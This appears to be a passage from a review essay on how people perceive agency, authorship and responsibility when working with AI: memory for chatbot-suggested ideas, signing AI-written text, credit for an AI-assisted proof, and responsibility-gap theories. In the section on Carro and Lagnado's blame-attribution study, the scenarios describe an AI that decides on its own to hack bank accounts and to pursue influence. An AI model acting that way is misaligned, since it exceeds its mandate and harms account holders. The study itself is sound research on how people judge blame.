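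A cadet who stopped working out the risks and just followed the AI's advice would have contributed less, even though the decisions came out the same. The advice was nearly always sound, so Salatino and colleagues could not tell whether cadets agreed with the advice or just obeyed it. To find out, a tester would have to include bad recommendations and see who rejects them.

In a later experiment by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. At least part of this reduction may have been justified, because the advice had changed what they did.

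The two experiments gave opposite results on the implicit measure. In the 2025 experiment, the implicit sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult trials, whereas in the earlier one binding was weaker there (119 milliseconds, against 147 and 146 in the two easier kinds of trial). The self-ratings fell in both experiments, so that result is more dependable.

### Credit for success and blame for failure

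People are often said to take credit when a machine's work turns out well and blame the machine when it doesn't. Testing this requires cases where the person contributed the same amount and only the result differed.

The space-bar trials in the ghost game meet that condition. The computer chose the direction at random, so the same key press won points on some trials and lost them on others. People gave themselves little credit either way, which counts against the idea that users automatically claim any success. However, the ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall after a loss, and only points were at stake.

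When people could choose the direction, they steered towards the points on 99.23 per cent of trials, so Didion and colleagues had too few losses to analyse. The experiment therefore lacks the more revealing comparison and can't show whether people disown a specific command that goes wrong. Revealing the position of the points only after the ghost had moved would be a simple way to find out. Specific commands would then lead to wins and losses equally often, and the person's contribution would be the same in both cases.

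The shock experiments measured binding after harmful and harmless outcomes, with mixed results. In the first, people estimated the delay as 13 milliseconds longer when the victim received a shock, which would suggest less agency over harm, but the difference disappeared after correcting for the actual delays. In the second, agents' estimates were about 29 milliseconds longer after a shock, while commanders showed no effect. The 2022 experiment was inconclusive. A shock also earned money, so it was not simply a bad outcome for the person who ordered it.

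By contrast, success had a very large effect on claims of authorship in Schreiner and colleagues' experiments, where people aimed a pen at a target they could not see themselves reach. This may be because they were trying to produce a particular result and could take a hit as evidence of their own skill, unlike people who had only pressed the space bar. A user who gives an agent a definite goal is more like the person with the pen, so success should raise their claim even if the agent found its own way to the goal, though this remains a prediction.

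Even a clear drop in self-ratings after failure would not prove that people blame the machine. Participants in the ghost game rated only how much they had caused the movement, and cadets in the drone experiments rated only how responsible they felt. Someone who rates their own responsibility at 40 per cent may assign the rest to the machine, its makers, bad luck or nobody.

### One instruction and many steps

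The ghost moved about a second after the key press, with only the computer's spoken word in between. By contrast, an agent told to "deal with this month's invoices" may work for an hour, and the user may see nothing until it finishes. None of the experiments on felt agency described here tested such a long, unseen process. Pfister and colleagues discuss longer chains of command but call their ideas about them highly speculative.

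Intentional binding can be measured only over a few seconds, so researchers who study long runs have to rely on what people say and check it against logs.

In longer runs, a user can also specify every detail of an action without seeing it. Suppose the bookkeeper has 50 invoices that each require four decisions: whether to pay, how much, to which account and when. If she writes "pay everything that is due" and the agent works out the rest, she has settled 50 of the 200 decisions. If she writes "pay each due invoice in full, on its due date, to the account we have on file", she has settled all 200 without looking at a single invoice. She may well say that the agent made a particular payment, because she never saw it, even though her rule fixed every detail.

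With the shorter instruction, the user is more likely to claim too much authorship than too little. If all the payments arrive, the result looks exactly like what she asked for, and nothing reminds her that the agent chose the accounts and dates. The ghost game suggests that people notice when they have left a choice open, but the only choice in that game was between left and right, and the computer announced it aloud each time. An agent that works out of sight makes choices that the user may not know existed.

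Distance could reduce her claim, but existing experiments do not show by how much. People claimed the ghost's movement after a specific command even though the computer acted in between, and commanders claimed nearly as much responsibility as people who pressed the key themselves. People can therefore make a strong claim even when there is one intermediary. Longer runs usually involve more delay, more steps and more choices left to the agent, and each of these might affect the judgement differently.

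A tester could separately vary the number of decisions left to the agent, the delay before it reports back, and the result users are told about. Users would give an agent the same instruction, which would leave either 2 or 50 decisions open. The agent would report back at once in some runs and an hour later in others, and a random half of each group would learn that the result was good. The tester would ask some users before they learned the result, and others afterward, who had settled particular decisions, including some that the instruction had fixed. If users claimed fewer decisions when only the delay changed, they would be under-claiming, since a late report does not change what they contributed.

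## Text and ideas produced with AI

Suppose the bookkeeper asks a chatbot how her firm could reduce late payments. It suggests a small discount for customers who pay within ten days, and she writes a paragraph recommending this to her manager. A week later he asks whose idea the discount was.

The bookkeeper can't rely on bodily sensation to judge whether the idea was hers. When a machine moves people's fingers, they can sometimes feel that they did not start the movement. An idea from a chatbot comes with no such feeling, and a sentence on a screen looks the same whoever wrote it. The bookkeeper typed her paragraph herself, but she would have pressed the same keys if the discount had been her own idea.

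### How people work out where an idea came from

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, explain how people judge whether an idea was theirs or the AI's using the source monitoring framework, the dominant theory of source memory. It holds that people infer where a memory came from by examining its features, such as what they saw, when and where it happened, how they felt and what mental work they did. For example, if a bookkeeper remembers weighing up late fees before she thought of offering a discount, that would suggest to her that the idea was her own, whereas remembering that she read it in a list in the chat window would suggest that it wasn't. When such details are faint, people rely on how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

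These clues are less useful after someone has worked with a chatbot. The bookkeeper read the suggestion, thought about it and put it into her own words, so she remembers the mental effort even though the idea came from elsewhere. Language models also produce text that is easy to read, and people can mistake this ease for a sign that they wrote it.

People made similar mistakes before chatbots existed. They usually recognise things they produced better than things they only read, but they can still forget who produced what. Zindulka and colleagues describe an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material from an experimenter. They later attributed much of it to the wrong source. People in brainstorming groups also unknowingly claim each other's ideas as their own.

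### Forty ideas, a week later

Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember a chatbot's part in their work. They gave 184 people in the United States and Britain eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants produced five ideas of one to three keywords each, and then a sentence explaining each idea. They had to use a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and do the rest unaided. As a result, participants explained some of the chatbot's ideas themselves and used the chatbot to explain some of their own.

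About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and said which they remembered working on. For each of those, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and whether they had come up with the sentence on their own or with AI support, rating their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Only 18 people had guessed beforehand that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work.

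| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Remembered working on it | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct | Confidence about idea's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The figures are estimates from a statistical model and are more useful for comparing the four combinations than as exact rates. For example, the paper reports that people identified the source of 72.8 per cent of their sentences overall, which is lower than any of the four estimates for sentences. Judging by the paper's other results, the 97.6 per cent is probably a misprint for about 98.3.

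The bookkeeper's discount belongs in the second row, where people identified the idea's source correctly only 37.7 per cent of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time, and the margin of error, from 33.6 to 41.9 per cent, makes chance an unlikely explanation for the lower score. People consistently favoured the wrong answer, "on my own". When they had written up the chatbot's ideas themselves, they claimed 62.3 per cent of those ideas as their own.

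To see where this preference comes from, it helps to convert the same figures into how often people claimed an idea as their own.

| Who wrote the sentence | Own ideas claimed | Chatbot's ideas claimed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 92.4% | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| Chatbot | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.2 |

By this calculation, people could tell their own ideas from the chatbot's about equally well regardless of who had written the sentence. But they were more likely to claim an idea as their own when they had written the sentence themselves, by 28 percentage points for their own ideas and 42 for the chatbot's. They seem to have judged who had the idea partly by who had written the sentence.

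Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixing human and AI work is especially bad for memory, and suggest that people who must rely on memory do a piece of work either entirely alone or entirely with AI. The calculation above suggests another explanation for the better scores in unmixed work. When the idea and the sentence have the same source, someone who guesses the idea's source from the sentence's source will be right. Unmixed work may therefore produce more correct answers without improving anyone's memory of where the idea came from.

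The same habit led people to credit AI with 36 per cent of their own ideas when the chatbot had written the sentence. If each combination accounts for a quarter of the ideas, people claimed about 60 per cent of the ideas overall, when only half were theirs. They claimed about half of the sentences, which was the correct share, but about 15 per cent of their answers about sentences were wrong, and the errors in the two directions cancelled out.

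### Separating memory from guessing

Some correct answers must have been guesses, so Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree to separate guessing from memory. This model treats each answer as the result of a series of steps, each with its own probability. A person recognises an old sentence with probability d, and then remembers its source with probability s. If they don't remember the source, they guess "with AI" with probability β and "on my own" with probability 1 − β. They mistake a new sentence for an old one with probability f.

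For a sentence that the person recognises, the probability of a correct answer is

s + (1 − s)β if the source was the AI, and

s + (1 − s)(1 − β) if it was the person.

| Probability | Ideas | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an old sentence (d) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Remembering the source (s) | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Guessing "with AI" (β) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Mistaking a new sentence for an old one (f) | 0.29 | 0.29 |

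Under these estimates, out of 100 ideas from the chatbot, a typical person would recognise the sentences for 86 and remember the source of about 34 of those. They would guess the source of the other 52, attributing about 22 to the AI and about 30 to themselves.

People who had forgotten where a sentence came from tended to guess that it came from the AI. This counts against the theory that text feels like one's own when it is easy to read. Unsure participants may instead have treated polished writing as a sign that a sentence came from the chatbot, since 58 per cent of them said they had relied on stylistic features such as tone, length or British and American usage.

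However, the model cannot explain the most striking result, because it uses the same probabilities for all ideas, whoever wrote the sentence. It predicts that people will correctly attribute 65 per cent of the chatbot's ideas they recognise. In the experiment, they correctly attributed 37.7 per cent when they had written the sentence and 79.3 per cent when the chatbot had. If people really remembered the source of 39 per cent of the chatbot's ideas that they had put into sentences themselves, they would have scored at least 39 per cent on them even if every guess had been wrong. Their memory must therefore have depended on who wrote the sentence, and their guesses probably did too.

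Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge that the model fails to reproduce how answers varied together, and advise treating its estimates as averages. They also say the model validated their results. But it has no separate estimates for work done with and without AI, so it cannot show that using AI made people's memory worse. The evidence for that comes from directly comparing the four combinations.

### Confidence in wrong answers

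People were almost as confident in the answers they usually got wrong as in those they usually got right. Their confidence about an idea's source averaged 80.0 when they had written up the chatbot's idea and 85.2 when they had done everything themselves. In unaided work, they were 10.6 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For the chatbot's ideas they had written up, the difference was 0.8 points and could easily be due to chance. The bookkeeper's manager would therefore learn very little by asking her how sure she was that the discount was her idea.

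At the end, participants estimated what percentage of their answers were correct. Their estimates were 12 per cent too high for ideas and 6 per cent too high for sentences, relative to their actual scores. Someone who got half of the ideas right would have guessed about 56 per cent. Estimates for ideas also correlated only weakly with actual scores (0.13).

Some of the participants' apparent overconfidence may come from a mismatch between what they estimated and how they were scored. They estimated how many sources they had identified, but the score also included points for rejecting new sentences and counted every old sentence they failed to recognise as an error. The result also concerns how well people thought they remembered, so it is not evidence that they overrate the quality of the work they do with AI.

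### How far the results apply

When participants used the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete words from it. This gave Zindulka and colleagues a clear record of who had produced what, but people normally rewrite a chatbot's suggestions and add to them. Rewriting might give them more clues to where the text came from, or more reason to think it was theirs.

The second session also showed participants only the sentences, so they had to recall the ideas behind them. That could explain why they judged the idea by the sentence, and why they remembered the sources of sentences better. Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants were remembering rather than just recognising the chatbot's style, because their accuracy was roughly 80 to 90 per cent, far above the 50 to 55 per cent that people achieve in studies of detecting AI-generated text. But participants were judging sentences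 that might be their own, and most people know their own style better than a stranger's.

No participants worked with a human partner, so the experiment cannot show whether chatbots cause more confusion than colleagues do. It also had no test on the first day, so some errors may have been there from the start. It is still fairly safe to conclude that the manager should look for the discount's first appearance in the chat history to find out whose idea it was, because the polished paragraph shows only who wrote it up.

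### Signing text that someone else wrote

People also put their names to text that they know they did not write. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to imagine they were visiting New York and produce four postcards to a friend. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For the other three they used GPT-3, an early large language model. They changed up to 30 words of its draft for one postcard, chose from three drafts for another, and accepted the only draft on offer for the last. They then uploaded each postcard to a blog-style website with an empty field for the author's name. Afterwards they marked, on a line from "me" to "AI", who each text should belong to.

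In a study by Draxler and colleagues, participants mostly said that the AI-generated postcards should belong to the AI. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI in the author field, and most entered their own name. Even when they had simply accepted a draft, 23 left AI out. The researchers call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

People felt more in control when they changed a few words of a draft than when they chose or accepted one, but changing words made no detectable difference to whose text they thought it was. It also made no detectable difference whether the model had been fine-tuned on the participants' own writing or they had only been told it had, but with 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

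A name on a postcard is weak evidence of over-claiming, because it usually identifies the sender. The friend and the holiday were also imaginary, so participants had little reason to worry about misleading anyone. Seventeen of the 30 thought labelling AI-assisted texts should not be compulsory. One of them described the AI as "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". The same behaviour would be a false claim on a student's essay, where the name is supposed to identify the writer.

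In a second study, 96 people received two ready-made postcards and believed that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter the other. They were more inclined to say the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human. The mismatch between whose text they thought it was and whom they named as author was therefore larger for the supposedly human ghostwriter, so it is not limited to AI.

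Writers seem to give AI less credit than they give human helpers. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a paper on creative writing with AI, notes that participants in research on AI ghostwriters claimed authorship more often when AI had helped them than when a person had. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) reports that writers are far less likely to credit AI than human collaborators. It also distinguishes disclosing that AI was involved from explaining what the AI contributed. For example, if a bookkeeper told her manager only that she had "used AI", the manager would not know whether a discount she proposed was her idea or the AI's.

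### Private feeling, memory and public claim

If the bookkeeper tells her manager that the discount was her idea, she may have forgotten that the chatbot suggested it. Or she may remember but think that a chatbot needs no credit. In that case, she might even privately feel that the idea was not really hers, as most of the postcard writers did when they signed.

The manager cannot tell which of these cases applies from what she says in a meeting. He could ask her in private, without threat of blame, what the chatbot suggested, and compare her answer with the chat history. If she says it suggested the discount, she remembers correctly and only her public claim was wrong. A record of who contributed what would help someone who has forgotten, while someone who remembers but leaves the AI out needs a clear rule about when to credit it.

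### What makes a text feel like one's own

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes earlier research which found that the less people write, the less they feel a text is theirs. Their sense of ownership also falls when AI supplies the ideas. Paragraph-long AI suggestions can improve the writing but make it feel less like the writer's own.

Other people's judgements follow a similar pattern. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues in which people gave a creator less credit for authorship the more outside help the creator received. The drop in credit did not depend entirely on whether the help came from a person or an AI.

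As with the automated aircraft, these declines may be accurate. *Authorship Drift* (2026) compares what people claim when they write with language models to what they did, and notes that few studies have systematically examined both.

Factors other than the amount of text also matter to writers. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a writing assistant for people who answer posts in online mental health communities. It could draft a whole reply or suggest changes to one the user had written. Fifteen people used it to answer real posts and then described the experience in interviews. Their sense of ownership depended partly on whether the message was their own and whether they had decided how to express it.

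This seems to conflict with the postcard study, where choosing between drafts did not make people feel that the text was more theirs. The results may differ because the postcard writers had no real holiday to describe and no real friend to write to, whereas someone who answers a distressed stranger often has something to say before the AI offers any wording.

Such a person is right to claim the message, even if the AI supplied most of the words. But the interviews cannot show how often the message came first, because someone who reads a sympathetic draft and agrees with it may later believe they had meant to say it all along. Researchers could test this by asking people to write down their main point before they see the draft, then checking whether the final reply makes that point or one the AI introduced.

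Participants also worried about what Kim and colleagues call authorship spillover. If AI help became common, they expected readers to suspect its use even in replies that someone had written entirely alone, and to give the writers too little credit. This was a prediction by 15 people, and the study did not test how readers would react.

### Avatars that speak for their users

Speech, unlike text on a screen, normally gives people strong evidence that they produced it, because they feel themselves speak and hear their own voice. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes a prototype in which an avatar speaks for the user. The user wears a virtual-reality headset, controls the avatar and answers a question aloud. Software transcribes the answer, a language model rewrites or extends it, and the avatar speaks the new version in either a copy of the user's voice or a neutral synthetic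 one.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested how this affects users. They plan to vary the voice and whether the avatar repeats the user's point, improves on it or argues for the opposite conclusion. The last condition should be the most informative. If people accept more responsibility for an opinion they do not hold when they hear it in their own voice, the voice must be affecting their judgement, because the words and their own contribution are the same.

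The avatar currently takes about 11.6 seconds to answer. This delay may weaken the effect, because it gives people plenty of time to notice that the new speech does not come from their own mouth. Even with the delay, people may remember a week later that they heard their own voice make an argument, but forget that software wrote it. Zhang and colleagues plan to ask about agency and authorship right after each conversation, so a later memory test would be a useful addition.

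### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community has confirmed that it is correct.

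*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes what he and Claude contributed at each stage. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them work on a combination of two very different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and that he guided them to the right counterpart in the full problem. He gives Claude most of the credit for what followed, writing that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also credits Claude with a surprising suggestion about how long a chain of certain mathematical constructions, called theta lifts, should be.

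Such an account is more useful than a statement that he did, say, 30 per cent of the work, because someone with the chat logs could check each part, such as who first proposed combining the two ideas and who suggested the length of the chain. They could not tell from the logs whether Claude could have managed without him. Researchers could estimate that by giving the problem many times, with and without his plan, to a version of the same model that had not learned of the proof.

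Outsiders have emphasised Alpöge's contribution more than he did. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have found the proof alone and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. Marcus gives no evidence from the logs. A large human contribution would also support his argument that the proof does not mean human-level AI has arrived. Alpöge has a reason to praise Claude, because he works for the company that makes it.

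Both accounts may be right. If the proof needed both Alpöge's plan and the steps that Claude found, Alpöge and Claude each score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, even if Claude did most of the mathematics.

A person can be indispensable without contributing any mathematics. Anthropic describes an earlier result for which the human, Jarred, mostly sent Claude encouragement such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". This seems to have helped Claude get over its initial doubts that it could make progress. If Claude would otherwise have given up, Jarred also scores 1. But on Xie and colleagues' measure, his messages would count for almost nothing, because they would hardly help anyone predict the text of the proof.

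A paper's author list cannot show such differences. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI has published recent mathematical results under its own name, Anthropic has listed Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, asks people to disclose their use of AI but reserves credit for humans. Someone who contributed only encouragement could be the sole author under that rule, and a mathematician who supplied the plan might not be listed at all under Anthropic's practice.

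David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several roles, including having the idea, writing the text and being able to answer questions about it. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, asks contributors about some of these roles separately, requiring them to state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. Their understanding matters to readers who have questions, but it doesn't show how much they contributed, since a person can fully understand a proof that an AI found without them.

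## Assigning responsibility when felt and actual authorship differ

Suppose an investigator finds that a bookkeeper released a misdirected payment, that her screen did not show the account number, and that she feels the AI agent made the mistake. The investigator must still decide what the bookkeeper is responsible for. Philosophers usually approach such questions by asking what the person controlled and knew.

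### Control and knowledge

Under the usual conditions, which Matthias (2004) states in *The responsibility gap*, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can freely decide what to do, and can choose among suitable alternatives. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, likewise ask how much control a person had over the process that led to an outcome and how foreseeable the outcome was, as well as what the person intended.

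Both conditions depend partly on what the person could have done. The bookkeeper could not edit the account number, but if a link on the screen opened the invoice, she could have compared the numbers and refused the payment. Her ignorance excuses her only if a reasonable check would not have revealed the error.

A person can be responsible for an action without feeling a sense of agency over it. A driver who arrives home with no memory of steering is still responsible for running a red light on the way. In *Action, agency and responsibility*, Frith (2013) traces people's sense of responsibility to their vivid awareness of being in control. This awareness may explain why people feel responsible, but the feeling can change while their contribution stays the same, as it did when participants in Nierula and colleagues' study broke virtual objects through two different interfaces.

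The sense of agency still matters because it provides some evidence of what a person controlled and knew. It may also affect how carefully they act, since someone who sees a task as the machine's job may not check it.

### Four cases

| | Feels like the author | Does not feel like the author |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed | A bookkeeper types in the account number from a forged invoice | A manager's old rule lets an agent pay a false invoice |
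| Did not contribute | A user claims a robotic arm's movement that the system made | An agent pays a false invoice while the bookkeeper is on leave |

In the first case, the bookkeeper enters the account number herself and sends the money. She is right to think she made the payment. But the forgery would have passed every check she could reasonably have made, so she is not to blame.

Suppose a manager tells an agent in March to pay every invoice under $500 without asking, and in June it pays a false one for $480. The manager has forgotten the rule and sincerely says the agent was tricked. But his rule meant nobody would check the invoice, and he could have foreseen that some small invoices would be false. He is responsible for taking that risk, though it may have been sensible if checking small invoices cost more than the occasional loss. Some people may even prefer to be in his position,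 since people requested much more cheating when they could leave the details to a machine.

A paralysed woman controls a robotic arm through a brain-computer interface. During a test, researchers occasionally disconnect the decoder and replay an earlier movement. On one of these trials, the arm knocks hot tea over a visitor. "That was me," she says, "I lost concentration." Her mistake is an ordinary one. Participants in a study by Evans and colleagues also claimed control over a randomly moving cursor. But her brain signals had no effect on the arm, so she did not spill the tea. The researchers are more responsible, because they replayed a movement next to a hot drink. For the same reason, she would deserve no credit if the movement had caught a falling cup.

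In the last case, the bookkeeper took no action that contributed to the payment and doesn't feel that she contributed, so she normally wouldn't be responsible for it. But if her job included suspending the agent before she went on leave, and she forgot, her omission contributed to the payment. She would then be answerable for that omission, even though she doesn't feel like the author of the payment.

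Changing only how these people feel would not change what they are to blame for. Changing what they could have controlled or known would.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Someone was responsible for the risk in the manager's case. Matthias argues that learning machines also produce harm for which nobody is responsible. In one of his examples, a robotic pet discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. His argument has six steps:

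1. People can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it operates, partly in response to its surroundings. Neither its maker nor its operator can then fully predict or control what it does.
3. In a growing number of situations, nobody can make up for this by supervising the machine, because it has more information than a person or works too fast.
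4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. The gap will therefore remain unless society finds a new way to deal with responsibility for what these machines do.

The first step is open to challenge, because someone can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act that causes it. The pet's maker could not have known that it would gallop into this child, but could have known that a robot which experiments with its gait in a family home might hurt someone.

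Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without adequate warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift does on a given day. He adds that statistics about how well most lifts perform do not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. That is true, but people are often responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, such as when a driver speeds past a school. So under his argument, someone could still be responsible for the risk even if nobody is responsible for the machine's particular act.

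The third step also needs checking in each case. Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert verify every output, because people build machines such as automatic cancer detectors for places that have no expert. But the bookkeeper was at her desk and could refuse the payment. Whether the argument applies to her depends on whether she had enough time and information to decide well whether to refuse it.

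### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, and that these can arise without machine learning. Companies and bureaucracies can produce them even without AI when many people each contribute a little to a bad result.

A culpability gap, which Matthias describes, arises when people's actions cause harm but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their actions to one another. For example, a doctor who relied on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.

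The public accountability gap concerns officials and public bodies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite cases where private contractors could not or would not say why their software for allocating welfare benefits had failed. Citizens then have nobody who can explain the decision to them.

The fourth gap, in active responsibility, concerns future harm. People who design or use AI may not realise that they have a duty to prevent it, or may lack the ability or motivation to do so. For example, an engineer may sincerely believe that they have no responsibility for what customers do with the product.

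Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, the bookkeeper's employer could compensate the supplier in full even if nobody could explain where the wrong account number came from.

### Being answerable and feeling answerable

Experiments on the sense of agency measure whether people feel responsible for an action, which is different from whether they are responsible. In an experiment by Salatino and colleagues, military cadets felt less responsible when a system recommended whether to attack, but they still made every decision themselves, so they were answerable for each one.

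People can also feel responsible for outcomes they could not control. If a car's steering fails without warning and causes an accident the driver could not have prevented, the driver may feel guilty for years, even though nobody was to blame.

A fall in people's ratings of their own responsibility is therefore not evidence of a culpability gap. It is more relevant to active responsibility, because people who feel less responsible may take less care. Whether they do take less care needs separate evidence, because the cadets' decisions did not get worse.

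The two problems also need different remedies. A rule requiring the employer to refund misdirected payments settles who will compensate the supplier, but it doesn't change how the bookkeeper feels. Changing the screen could make her feel more like the author without giving her any more control.

### Are the gaps real, and are they bad?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts writers on responsibility gaps into three groups: those who doubt the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think they are a serious problem.

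In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. On such a view, blaming someone for a deliberate wrong is only one way to respond to harm. People can also demand an explanation, insist on repairs or withdraw the system.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that nobody has control. He argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that people can be responsible because they are in command. A commander who could have withheld an order had some control over the result, even if the weapon chose its own target. By the same reasoning, the manager had some control over the false invoice through his rule.

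Another reply, from Simpson and Müller, is that such gaps are not new. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their argument, bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and society accepts this if people took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk to each person as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care with AI. Engineers have long experience of bridges, whereas an AI system's behaviour can surprise everyone involved.

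Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator and have equally strong claims to it. Whichever patient a doctor chooses, the doctor may feel guilty for years, which helps nobody. Leaving the choice to a machine would spare the doctor that guilt. The argument is persuasive when no option is better than another. It does not excuse the misdirected payment, because there was a right account. Even in the ventilator case, the hospital would still have to answer for the criteria it gave the machine.

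Others propose that people should take responsibility for more than they controlled. Enoch (2012), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, argues that people can make themselves responsible for something by taking responsibility for it, and sometimes ought to. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may owe the neighbour an apology and a new window, even if no parent could have prevented the damage. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, applies a similar idea to computing professionals, who in his view are morally entangled with the systems they design.

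Under this proposal, victims have someone who will explain, apologise and put things right, and nobody has to pretend that they foresaw the harm. The difficulty is deciding who that person should be.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers at the expense of someone who had little control. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Discussion of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

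If a bookkeeper approves an AI agent's mistaken payment, her employer and the agent's developer can both point out that a human approved it. That is true, but it does not show that she could have caught the error. If the only rule is that somebody must take responsibility, it will tend to fall on her because her name is on the approval.

Enoch's and Goetze's proposals can withstand this objection if the duty falls mainly on the people who designed the system, chose to use it or profit from it. Separating amends from blame also helps. The bookkeeper can ring the supplier, apologise and help recover the money without agreeing that the error was hers.

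### How outsiders divide the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how uninvolved people assign blame. In five online experiments, British and American participants read about a bank hack that cost people money. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

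In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to make money and that the system had decided to do so by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42, and they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user at 87 and the AI at 47. In another version, the AI chose even the goal, having concluded after its interaction with the user that money would bring it influence. Participants still blamed the user at 49, about the same as when the user had set the goal of making money (50). That is a lot of blame for someone who had asked for neither the goal nor the hacking, though an average near the middle of the scale may hide sharp disagreement.

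In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table compares average blame for the same act.

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Set only the goal of making money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the means | 94 | 74 |

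Humans received 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI for doing the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because participants saw the AI as less autonomous. That would be a good reason to blame a human more for carrying out an order, because a human can refuse. The comparison is less clear for the party that set only the goal, since swapping the roles changed both parties at once. Participants may have blamed the human user partly for giving an open-ended task to a risky machine, which an AI instructing a human does not do.

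These results only partly support Elish's worry. Participants judged humans more harshly for the same act, but they did not put all the blame on the nearest human. When the AI had chosen the crime, they blamed it more than the user. Carro and Lagnado also cite studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed humans less than the systems, so the pattern may depend on the setting.

In the fourth experiment, people blamed the user less when the story included a developer who had either ignored a worrying safety test or never run one, but they blamed the AI about as much. The drop in blame for the user was clearest when the user had set only the goal, although in that version the user had also left the AI unsupervised.

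In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had set only the goal fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both stories. The figures come from separate groups, the later one older on average, so the description may not explain the whole difference. People who write accident reports should still be careful, because readers may blame an operator less merely because a diagram divides the machine into more parts.

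### Acts performed through a brain-computer interface

Criminal law normally requires an act, which both the American Model Penal Code and German law understand as a bodily movement controlled by the will. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Doing Things with Thoughts* that, on a literal reading, a person who keeps still and deliberately uses a brain-computer interface to make a distant machine injure someone has not acted. Courts might treat a prosthetic arm as part of the body, but they could hardly treat a machine in another building that way.

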